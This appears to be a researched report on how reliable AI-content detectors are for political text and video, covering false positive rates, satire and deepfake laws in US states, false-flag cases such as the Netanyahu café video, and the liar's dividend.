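Pangram and GPTZero, two of the leading commercial tools, label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". GPTZero also rates its confidence as low, medium or high. (ZeroGPT is a separate company.) *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested both tools on applications to a US master's program in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words, on subjects including leadership and public service, so the essays are closer to political writing than most test material.

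The rates below are for application essays from 2020 to 2022. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so practically all of these essays were written by people.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
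| GPTZero, "AI" with any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts as well as "AI" ones multiplied Pangram's false positives by more than ten. If a platform, newspaper or election authority acted on both verdicts but quoted the rate for "AI" verdicts alone, it would badly underestimate its false positives.

The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of texts a person writes. If Pangram's errors in 2020 had fallen on essays at random, a rate of 1.4% per essay would have affected 6.8% of applicants who submitted five. The actual figure was 6.3%, so the errors were spread across many writers rather than concentrated on a few whose style tends to be flagged. At 1.4% per text, a candidate who published 100 genuine texts of this length would have a 76% chance of at least one "AI" or "mixed" verdict.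 If only "AI" verdicts counted, at a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. That is an improvement on 2023, but the standard errors suggest a sample of only about 4,000 applicants in those three years. GPTZero wrongly labeled about 0.8% of them "AI" with high confidence, or some 30 people, which is too few to rule out a modest gap. These applicants also wrote English well enough to apply to a competitive American program. Detectors might wrongly flag a local candidate who writes English with difficulty more often.

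### Web pages and frontier models

On a wider mix of writing, including news, fiction and student essays, the best tools' error rates were at least as low. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram with leading general-purpose AI models that were asked whether a person or an AI had written a document. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one as AI-generated and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Both caught about 97% of fully AI-generated texts.

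Those results have conditions that matter for political text. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, excluded all non-English documents because they suspected machine translation. The documents in their collection average 751 words, much longer than most social media posts. Among news articles published after the frontier models' release, the models flagged 0.5% to 5% of those Pangram had labeled human. Some of the flagged articles may be AI text that Pangram missed, since nobody could verify who wrote them.

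Old documents may also be easier to identify as human-written. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the document as evidence that it was older than language models. A statement from a current campaign would not contain this clue. However, when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, the strongest models changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose.

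Some chatbots are less accurate. On a sample of 860 documents, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly labeled about 14% of the fully human ones as AI prose, while the strongest closed models mislabeled none or 0.4%. A voter who pastes a speech into a chatbot could therefore face either error rate, depending on the model.

Error rates also differ by type of site. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that an open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. They corrected their estimates separately for language, type of site and text length. An average error rate for the whole web is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on a ministry's pages.

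### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics say they have been falsely accused of using AI, and attribute this to their formal or repetitive style. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2025) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, comparing posts from 13 forums about autism with posts from 12 general forums.

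The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It flagged shorter posts more often, and posts in the autism forums were shorter on average. But when the researchers kept only posts of more than 300 words and cut each to exactly 300, the gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%. Perplexity does not explain the gap either, since it was slightly higher in the autism forums.

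The difference is small but statistically significant, about four or five extra flags per thousand posts. The forum is only a rough guide to whether a writer is autistic, and mixing autistic and non-autistic writers would tend to hide part of any true gap. Some of the posts were written after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags may be correct. Results from one 2019 detector are weak evidence about whether Pangram or GPTZero has the same problem.

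The study's error rates also may not apply to other kinds of writing. When Park and colleagues tested a version of the same OpenAI detector, it flagged about 93% of their documents. The difference might come from the genre, the length of the texts or how each team ran the software, but nobody could have predicted one figure from the other.

### Text that AI has polished

Many people now ask a chatbot to correct their grammar, and detectors often flag the result. *Almost AI, Almost Human* tested detectors on human-written texts that AI models had edited to different degrees. GLTR flagged 6.83% of the untouched texts, but 40.87% after GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" edits. When Llama 2 7B, a small open model, was given the same request, ZeroGPT flagged 32.31% of the edited texts, Pangram 42.56% and GPTZero 64.71%. Detectors tended to flag more texts when the editing model was weaker, perhaps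 because weaker models changed more than they were asked to.

These versions date from early 2025 or earlier. According to Desai and colleagues, Pangram now labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain level. A benchmark that counts any AI editing as AI prose would label a text AI-written even if AI changed only 2% of its words, so two accurate detectors can disagree about the same press release.

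*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, 78 of them in political science. Among 79 political science abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 24.1% and GPTZero 15.2%, compared with 2.1% and 1.1% of chemistry abstracts.

Pangram made no errors on the 78 older political science abstracts, so its false positive rate in that field is probably below 4%. Even a 4% rate would account for only about 3 of its 19 flags on the newer abstracts. Real AI use is the more likely explanation for most of those flags, unless human academic style has also changed.

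After AI polishing, Pangram flagged about 80% of the newer abstracts and 64.4% of the older ones. Those edits may have gone beyond a grammar check, because the instructions also asked for text that sounded more human. The researchers then ran the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", software designed to evade detection, and the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the results. A campaign worker who openly uses AI to tidy a draft is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who disguises a fully generated one.

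This may now be the main way detectors disadvantage non-native writers. In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues treat that gap as a difference in AI use, which the program had banned. A politician or activist who writes in a second language has the same reasons to use AI help, which is usually allowed in politics. As with retouched photographs, whether flagging such a text is a mistake depends on the rule being enforced.

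### What parliamentary texts show

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, measured false positives on written ministerial statements from the UK and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. For each country, they trained a classifier on 1,400 texts from before mid-2021 and on AI versions that Gemini or GPT wrote from summaries of those texts.

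The classifier gives a weight to every word and pair of words, then adds up the weights. It labels a text as AI-generated if the total is zero or more, and anyone can inspect which phrases contributed. It was run on later texts that still predated ChatGPT, except for a few of the UK's 2022 statements.

| Genuine texts flagged | Judged whole | Flagged if any paragraph looks AI-written |
|---|---|---|
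| UK statements, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| UK statements, 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% |
| Swedish motions, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |

The rates for whole texts in 2021 and 2021–22 are each based on a single error, one in about 770 British statements and one in more than 2,800 Swedish motions, so the true rates could be as high as about 0.7% and 0.2%. The researchers tested how well the classifier catches AI text only on separate paragraphs, so it is unclear how much it would miss in whole documents.

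The paragraph method finds AI text inside a mostly human document, but it gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. In a separate test, the classifier flagged 6.2% of genuine British paragraphs and 4.3% of Swedish ones. At 6.2%, a statement with eight paragraphs would have a 40% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. To avoid such errors, Suvanto and colleagues ignored paragraphs with fewer than 30 words or scores close to zero. The table shows the resulting rates.

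A stricter cutoff brought the rate close to zero while still classifying about 90% of the British texts and 94% of the Swedish ones. But the researchers chose that cutoff using the same texts on which they counted errors, so it would probably produce a few more errors on new texts.

### What campaigns publish

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran Pangram 3 on 29,996 texts that US campaigns published between 2023 and 2025. The detector labeled 7.6% of the texts "AI" or "mixed". The rate was 7.5% for texts from campaign websites, 8.2% for posts on X and 3.7% for emails.

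Nobody knows which of these texts people wrote, so 7.6% is not a false positive rate. Isley and colleagues found that a slightly later version of Pangram, counting the same verdicts, wrongly flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of genuine essays. If the rates for campaign texts were similar, roughly 400 to 800 of the 2,280 or so flagged texts would be genuine, or between a sixth and a third. Counting only "AI" verdicts would sharply reduce the number of false flags but would also miss texts that mix human and AI writing. A journalist who named individual candidates based on these flags would wrongly accuse many of them.

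### How far the figures carry over to other political writing

None of these tests covers manifestos, press releases or transcripts of speeches. Suvanto and colleagues left out transcribed speeches because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk. They know of one other study of this kind, which tested a detector on labeled political speeches.

**Formulaic phrasing** may be less of a problem than it seems, at least for a detector trained on similar documents. One AI-written passage in the parliamentary test included the phrase "work with our partners to uphold our values and interests", which any foreign minister might say. The classifier could still separate most genuine statements from fakes because it also used hundreds of other words. A general detector has not been trained on similar documents. Training on the wrong examples can cause many false positives, as with the classifier that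 flagged 43% of human-written news articles in Morloher and colleagues' test. A detector that relies on perplexity would be a poor choice for a patriotic speech full of familiar quotations.

The low error rates of commercial detectors carry over least to **short posts**. Gueorguieva and colleagues had to drop every text under 70 tokens (words or parts of words), the minimum Pangram accepts. A 280-character post usually falls below that, and the X posts they did test averaged 125 tokens. The average British paragraph in the parliamentary data has about 45 words, close to the length of a full 280-character post. The 6.2% error rate on paragraphs is therefore a better starting point for short posts than the rate for whole statements, although ministers write differently from people on social media.

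Text that **speechwriters** write for a politician is still human writing, so flagging it as AI-generated is a false positive. If they used AI to write a speech that the politician then delivered, the flag would be correct about the text. But the speech would still have taken place, so the flag would be no reason to doubt a video of it.

**Translated statements** are the least tested. The Swedish results show that a detector trained for a language other than English can have a low error rate in that language, but they don't cover translations. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, a tool made mainly for English, caught only about 15% of AI texts on a multilingual benchmark. They report no simple false positive rate for translated political text.

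When an embassy uses software to translate a speech that its minister wrote without AI, the ideas are human but the English wording is machine-generated. The frontier models in Desai and colleagues' study judged ideas and wording separately. On documents with human ideas and AI prose, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 99.3% of the time and about the prose 81.2% of the time. For a translated speech, the label "human ideas, machine wording" would be far more useful to a reader than "AI-generated".

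## What happens to satire and parody?

A detector can correctly identify how someone made a satirical clip, but that doesn't help in deciding whether to remove it, because satire depends on what the clip means and whether viewers get the joke. No one appears to have published measurements of how often detectors flag satire, or of how much AI-made political content is satirical. US judges have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, partly because they covered satire, but Minnesota's law remains in force.

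### Four versions of one joke

Suppose four people make fun of the candidate who promised to close the bus depot. A comedian imitates the candidate on stage, and someone in the audience films it. An editor uses ordinary editing software to slow down real footage of the speech and loop the promise over circus music. A third person clones the candidate's voice to fake a promise to close the roads as well, and labels the video "parody". A fourth reposts that video without the label.

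Suppose also that the platform removes only synthetic media that misleads viewers about what a candidate said or did.

| | Correct detector verdict | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Comedian's impression | No flag | Leave up |
| Comic edit of real footage | No flag | Leave up |
| AI-made parody, labeled | Flag | Leave up |
| Same parody, reposted without its label | Flag | Restore the label; remove only if viewers would still be misled |

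A detector should flag the labeled AI parody but not the human impression, though moderators should treat both the same way. The detector should also flag a repost of the parody without the label, but that repost may need a different moderation decision. If the label was in the caption, the original and the repost could be identical video files, and a detector would give them the same score.

A perfect detector would also miss some deception. If someone posts only the audio of the comedian's impression and calls it a leaked phone call, the detector should pass it because the recording is genuine, but listeners will believe the candidate said those words. An editor can likewise cut the word "not" from a real sentence without using AI.

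Detectors may wrongly flag impressions and comic edits, since comedy relies on expressive delivery and changes in speed and pitch, which may confuse voice detectors. But nobody seems to have tested detectors on either.

A well-known real case of such a repost began on July 26, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it a parody and added a notice that sounds or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated. Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying that it was a parody or AI-made, according to the court opinion quoted in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. X users reposted the video more than 240,000 times.

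Fact-checkers often see satire shared without its context. According to PoliticsHome, a lot of misinformation is "simply humour that's been stripped of its context". A watermark in the file would survive some reposts that remove a caption, but it would show only that AI was involved, which was not in dispute.

Some jokes also need no label. Few voters would believe that a candidate plans to close every road in town, but many would believe that the candidate plans to close a second depot. The same voice clone could produce either line, so how much a clip misleads voters depends on what they already know.

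### Can software tell satire from deception?

Most tests of this question use text. *WISE* (2025) is a benchmark of 20,000 Reddit posts, half labeled satire or parody and half labeled misleading or manipulated. It includes only posts with titles longer than 50 characters, which leaves out many one-line jokes. It also omits true stories, so a model trained only on this task would have to label a genuine post either satire or fake news. A platform would first need another way to recognize genuine posts.

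*Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019) uses an older collection of 283 fake news stories and 203 satirical ones, mostly about American politics, published between January 2016 and October 2017. The collection's creators paired each fake story with a rebuttal from a reliable source. They labeled stories by content rather than publisher, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by learning which websites are satirical. A model that called every story fake would be 58% accurate.

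People almost certainly wrote all 486 of those stories, which predate modern text generators, so a perfect AI text detector would flag none of them, whether satire or fake news. For *Deceptive Humor*, Kasu, Biradar and Saumya (2025) used ChatGPT-4o to write humorous comments based on fabricated claims, in English and four Indian languages, and graded each comment's satire from 1 (subtle) to 3 (overt). A perfect detector would flag all of these comments. In both collections, knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the text would not help separate overt jokes from plausible lies.

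Kasu and colleagues built their collection because they believe humor can make a false claim harder to detect and more likely to spread. If they are right, a platform can't safely exempt everything that looks like a joke. But their collection is synthetic, so it can't show how real audiences react, and its comments are not specifically political.

The evidence on how often moderators act against satire is anecdotal. Readers have mistaken some headlines from The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, for real news, and fact-checking sites have reviewed them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions that the site's content had been "denounced and/or censored" as misinformation. The order gives no count and does not suggest that a detector was involved.

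### How much AI-made political content is satire?

Researchers have sorted political deepfakes by purpose, but their categories make it hard to tell what share is satire. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) used a detector to find likely deepfake images, then an AI model that reads images and text to assign each post one of seven intents. The "benign" category includes satirical political content along with metaphorical and symbolic images, but the "defamatory" category includes posts that mock someone. An AI picture ridiculing a party leader fits both, so neither category's share would be an estimate of satire.

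*Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) gave each video a single main intent, with separate categories for politics and entertainment, and put any video that portrayed politicians in the political category. Its 428 political videos may therefore include many comedy clips. Lin and colleagues took their political videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. According to *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024), the database's coders record how a deepfake frames its subject, for example as a story of conflict, morality or responsibility. A joke and a hoax about the same scandal could have the same frame.

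Full Fact and the University of Westminster instead classified items by the harm they could do. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers asked whether each item created a substantively false understanding or only a narrowly inaccurate one, and whether it could contribute to specific consequences, such as violence, financial loss, damage to health or changes in political attitudes.

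Of the 112 items, 94 (83.9%) were judged substantively false or misleading, but only 46 (41.1%) were judged to have substantive potential for specific harm. The other 66 had little or none, so at least 48 items were substantively false or misleading yet unlikely to do specific harm. A detector that correctly flagged all 112 would not have distinguished the 46 from the rest.

These figures can't be used as a count of satire. A joke that everyone understands creates no false belief, so it would probably never enter a collection of misinformation, while a joke that people took seriously might. The 112 items are also selected examples, not a random sample. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, but that share depends partly on what fact-checkers choose to examine.

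Any estimate of wrongful removals depends on the missing number, the share s of AI-made clips that are satire. If a detector catches satirical and other AI-made clips equally often, the share of removed clips that are AI-made but not satire is precision × (1 − s). At the 64% precision of the invented platform with 1,000 clips, that share is 58% if a tenth of the AI-made clips are satire and 32% if half are.

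### California's laws

More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (The Washington Times, 2026). Courts have examined only a few of them. The best-known case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, arose from the Harris parody.

Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and, on September 17, 2024, signed two bills aimed at such material. Kohls sued the same day. One of the laws, AB 2839, covered election media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and was likely to harm a candidate. Anyone who received such media could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer, which in a video had to stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as any other text, according to the 2024 ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*.

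Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024. In August 2025 he ruled that it violated the US and California constitutions and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments.

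California argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies, because parody does not pretend to be an authentic record. A spokesman for Newsom had earlier told Fortune (2024) that "satire remains alive and well in California". Mendez replied that ordinary people had believed the plaintiffs' videos were real, and that the state had once argued that a voter could have believed the Harris video. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered that video, the lawyer took no position. Mendez took this as a sign that the law was too vague for anyone to know how to obey it.

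The state also defended the disclaimer as a simple disclosure, like those in campaign finance. But it would have filled the screen on many videos, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory label on satire "would kill the joke". So large text inside the picture, the label that best survives reposting, also does the most damage to satire.

Third, California argued that political deepfakes spread too quickly and are too memorable for corrections to work. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threatened that interest. But a law that restricts political speech must use the least restrictive means, and the state had not shown that fact-checks, crowd-sourced notes on posts or existing defamation law would fail.

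Mendez's other objections are directly relevant to moderation. The law punished deceptive media that hurt a candidate but not media that helped one, which the court treated as viewpoint discrimination. The law also required guessing how media would affect voters. The court gave the example of an AI satire in which a candidate calls for open borders, which could win over some voters and repel others.

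The second law, AB 2655, bears more directly on automated removal. It would have required large platforms to take down deceptive deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down because of Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He declined to rule on the free speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. California has asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to revive the law, and X, the video platform Rumble and the Babylon Bee are asking it not to, MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports. Both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's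 lawyers. The lawyers argue that platforms facing such a duty would remove too much.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 banned recklessly distributing digitally made election messages that would convince a reasonable viewer that someone had said or done something they had not. The ban applied from February of each election year until the general election. On January 30, 2026, a federal judge struck down the law in a case brought by the Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

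Hawaii argued that self-described satire can't, by definition, fool a reasonable viewer. The judge pointed to the Bee headlines that people had mistaken for news, and found that O'Brien's images looked remarkably like the governor. As in California, the judge accepted the state's interest in fair elections but held that it had less restrictive options, including public education and existing law. The judge also objected that the term "digital technology" could cover any alteration to an image, however small. A law that broad covers the light AI edits on which detectors already disagree.

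Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law remains in force, though no court has yet ruled on whether it is constitutional. It makes sharing a deepfake a crime if the person depicted did not consent, an election is within 90 days, and the sharer intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks the law can lose the nomination or the office. The law has no exception for parody, but it covers only material "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it.

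Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabeled copy of the Harris video. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit appeals court ruled that Kohls had no standing to sue because he had no legal injury. His videos carried a parody label, so they were not deepfakes under the law. Kohls argued that fear of prosecution would stop other people from sharing them, but he offered no evidence that it had.

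Franson did have standing, because a reasonable person could take the unlabeled copy for real. The judges still refused to suspend the law, because Franson had voted for it and then waited 16 months to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state can keep enforcing the law while the case continues.

The state had argued, through two expert declarations, that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. One declaration cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and the trial judge excluded that declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The appeals court did not need to decide whether the state's argument was right. In a separate challenge by X, a judge denied the company an early ruling in its favor in December 2025 because it had not shown that the law could harm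 it, according to Weld's (2025) *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. X amended its complaint, and Minnesota's attorney general has asked the court to dismiss that version too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

The California and Minnesota laws use nearly the same test, whether a reasonable person would take the video for real. Yet Mendez concluded that California's law covered the Harris parody because it lacked the required disclaimer, while the Eighth Circuit concluded that Kohls's own label meant Minnesota's law did not cover it. The judges disagreed even though they knew how the video was made, so more accurate detection would not have helped them.

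### A platform's decision on a political joke

These rulings restrict governments, but platforms can still remove parodies under their own rules, which often also depend on whether a post is deceptive. Senator Amy Klobuchar said Musk's post broke X's policy against media that "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm".

In a 2021 case that did not involve AI, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, considered a version of the "two buttons" meme that Facebook had removed as hate speech. It showed a character with a Turkish flag for a face, sweating over a choice between calling the Armenian genocide a lie and saying that the Armenians had deserved it. Both buttons were hateful if read literally. Most of the board concluded that the post mocked the Turkish government's position, and that Facebook's exception for satire, which the company had not published in its rules,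 should have protected it. The board overturned the removal and recommended that Facebook give moderators enough time, and access to staff who know the local context, to judge whether a post is satire.

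## What harm does a wrong flag do?

In experiments, labeling genuine news headlines "AI-generated" lowered belief in them by about 2 percentage points, and labeling a genuine filmed confession a deepfake lowered belief in it by about 24 points. A wrong flag can also help a politician deny real footage, and opponents can deliberately trigger one. If a platform removes flagged content, voters can't see it, and an appeal may succeed only after they have voted.

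### The Netanyahu café video

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumors spread that Benjamin Netanyahu had died. He gave a press briefing on March 12, and social media users claimed it was AI-generated, saying that a still showed six fingers on one of his hands. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) found five fingers on each hand throughout the briefing. On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café in Jerusalem, in which he ordered coffee, joked about the rumors and held up both hands.

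Users then ran the clip through Hive and posted the 96.9% score. The café's pictures of the visit support the video, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in it to earlier footage of the interior. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI in the sound or the picture.

*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the clip to WITNESS, a human rights organization that specializes in video. WITNESS passed it to three independent expert teams, and none found significant evidence of AI manipulation. The experts thought the blurred background probably came from the phone's portrait mode, while Blachez and colleagues suspected a filter or light edit. Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions, so the cause of the flag remains uncertain.

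The rumor that Netanyahu was dead predated Hive's score, and he joked about it in the video. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17, according to monitoring data that Tuquero cites, and one post repeating it drew 8.3 million views. The score gave people who already believed the rumor what looked like neutral confirmation. X's chatbot Grok also called the video a deepfake, and Community Notes, the corrections that X users write, repeated unfounded claims about it. Netanyahu posted two more videos by March 17, the last with the US ambassador, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that suspicion persisted.

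The score was much weaker evidence than it looked. In the test by Lin and colleagues, Hive flagged 34% of fake political videos and 9% of genuine ones, so a flag was about 3.6 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine clip. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the café video was fake should have raised that to about 16% after a flag, far below 96.9%. The estimate is rough, because the 9% rests on three videos and a very high score may mean more than an ordinary flag.

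### The Myanmar confession

In March 2021, a month after Myanmar's military seized power, its television network broadcast a confession by Phyo Min Thein, the detained chief minister of the Yangon region. He said he had given cash, gold and silk to the ousted leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. His lips seemed out of sync with the sound, and people who had met him did not recognize the voice.

KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?* reports that viewers ran the confession video through the online detector Deepware, which gave a 90% chance that it was fake. Tech Monitor later reported that Deepware gave the video a score of 98%, while another company, Sensity, reached the opposite verdict. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told KrASIA that nobody should judge such an important video on these scores alone, because low resolution and compression make detection harder. In Coconuts'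 *Is this guy for real?*, Gregory considered a forced confession more likely than a deepfake and blamed compression for the video's visual oddities.

Later events support Gregory's view. iNFOnews reported that Phyo Min Thein repeated the allegations as a prosecution witness in October 2021, claiming to have handed over $600,000 and seven gold bars. Suu Kyi's lawyer told Myanmar Now that he kept his head down and had to be asked to speak louder. The testimony doesn't prove that the allegations were true or that he made them freely. But the military had little need to fabricate a video of a prisoner who would say the same thing in court. WITNESS (2021) concluded that the video "probably wasn't a deepfake", so the flag was probably a false positive, though this hasn't been proven.

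The flag led viewers to accuse the military of forging a video when it had more likely coerced a prisoner. A platform that removed the clip as synthetic would have deleted a record of that coercion. Gregory also warned that if people assumed everything was fake, the military could dismiss citizens' videos of its abuses as fake too.

### What a false label does to belief

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed 275 Americans a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Some watched a real recording of an actor, and others watched a deepfake made by swapping in another actor's face. Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video had been "identified and flagged" as a deepfake.

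| Judged the official guilty because of the video | No warning | General warning | Flagged as a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 89.7% (35 of 39) | 82.1% (32 of 39) | 65.8% (25 of 38) |
| Deepfake | 86.5% (32 of 37) | 62.5% (25 of 40) | 47.1% (16 of 34) |

The false flag on the real recording cut the share of people who relied on the confession by 24 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the true drop could be anywhere from about 6 to 42 points.

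The general warning also lowered the average guilt rating for the real recording, from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), even though it did not make viewers significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes.

A false flag did much less damage to a second real video. The researchers showed 223 people in Britain a video in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating a burger. The flag lowered the share whom the video convinced that she had eaten it from 83.3% to 78.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also barely changed how many thought the video was a deepfake. The two videos differed in subject, length and year of testing, so it is unclear why viewers accepted one false flag more readily than the other.

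For headlines, the effects are smaller but better measured. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in all. In the first, about 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines, and one group saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on half of the human-written headlines. This wrong label lowered perceived accuracy by 2.11 percentage points and willingness to share by 3.61 points. Labeling false headlines "False" had a much larger effect, 9.33 points.

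Altay and Gilardi found that labeling headlines had no effect on trust in news or journalists in general. But the headlines appeared without a source, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong label would damage trust in a particular newspaper or candidate.

Their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and Britain, helps explain the drop. People assumed the label "AI-generated" on a headline meant that AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style, the label had no significant effect. A campaign that used a chatbot to correct its grammar would probably lose less from a label describing that help than from one reading "AI-generated".

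Other studies of labels mostly have similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the same effect on perceived accuracy in a large, nationally representative sample of British adults. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews a range of studies, including one that found no significant effect of labels on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing.

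Label wording may explain part of the gap between headlines and the bribery video. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also describes a survey in which people took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean deliberately misleading, while "AI generated" described only how something was made. The type of content probably matters too, because readers can judge a headline partly by what they already know, but the video was the only evidence that the fictional official had taken a bribe.

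A machine can also mislabel true content as false rather than as AI-generated. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports a randomized experiment on political headlines, using an AI fact-checker that correctly identified 90% of false headlines. People who saw its verdicts did not become significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they believed true headlines less when it wrongly called them false. Fact-checks by humans did improve people's judgment.

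### The liar's dividend

On September 1, 2025, a video spread online of someone dropping a black bag and a long white object from an upstairs window of the White House. The next day a White House official told TIME that it showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone" (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hours later President Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, because the windows were sealed and bulletproof.

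Newsday (2025) quotes Trump's next remark: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, found that the shadows and the movement of the flags looked physically consistent, and detected no watermark.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw the politician claim that the story was misinformation or a deepfake, and others saw no response. The claim either stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore or blamed political opponents.

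Politicians gained support by claiming that written reports of a scandal were misinformation. Stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21, effects that political psychologists would consider medium-sized. In one experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Claiming misinformation won more support than apologizing, and it raised support even among people from the opposing party.

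The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for a politician who blamed opponents. That test took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections and nearly two years after the earlier video tests. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. Schiff and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of deepfakes or stronger partisanship might explain the gain, but they could not tell which.

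The study also found that the denials did not lower trust in the media. Evidence on whether the denials made people doubt the scandals was mixed. Four experiments either found no clear effect or did not test for one. In the fifth, which asked more directly whether the politician had made the remark, belief fell from 44% to about 35%.

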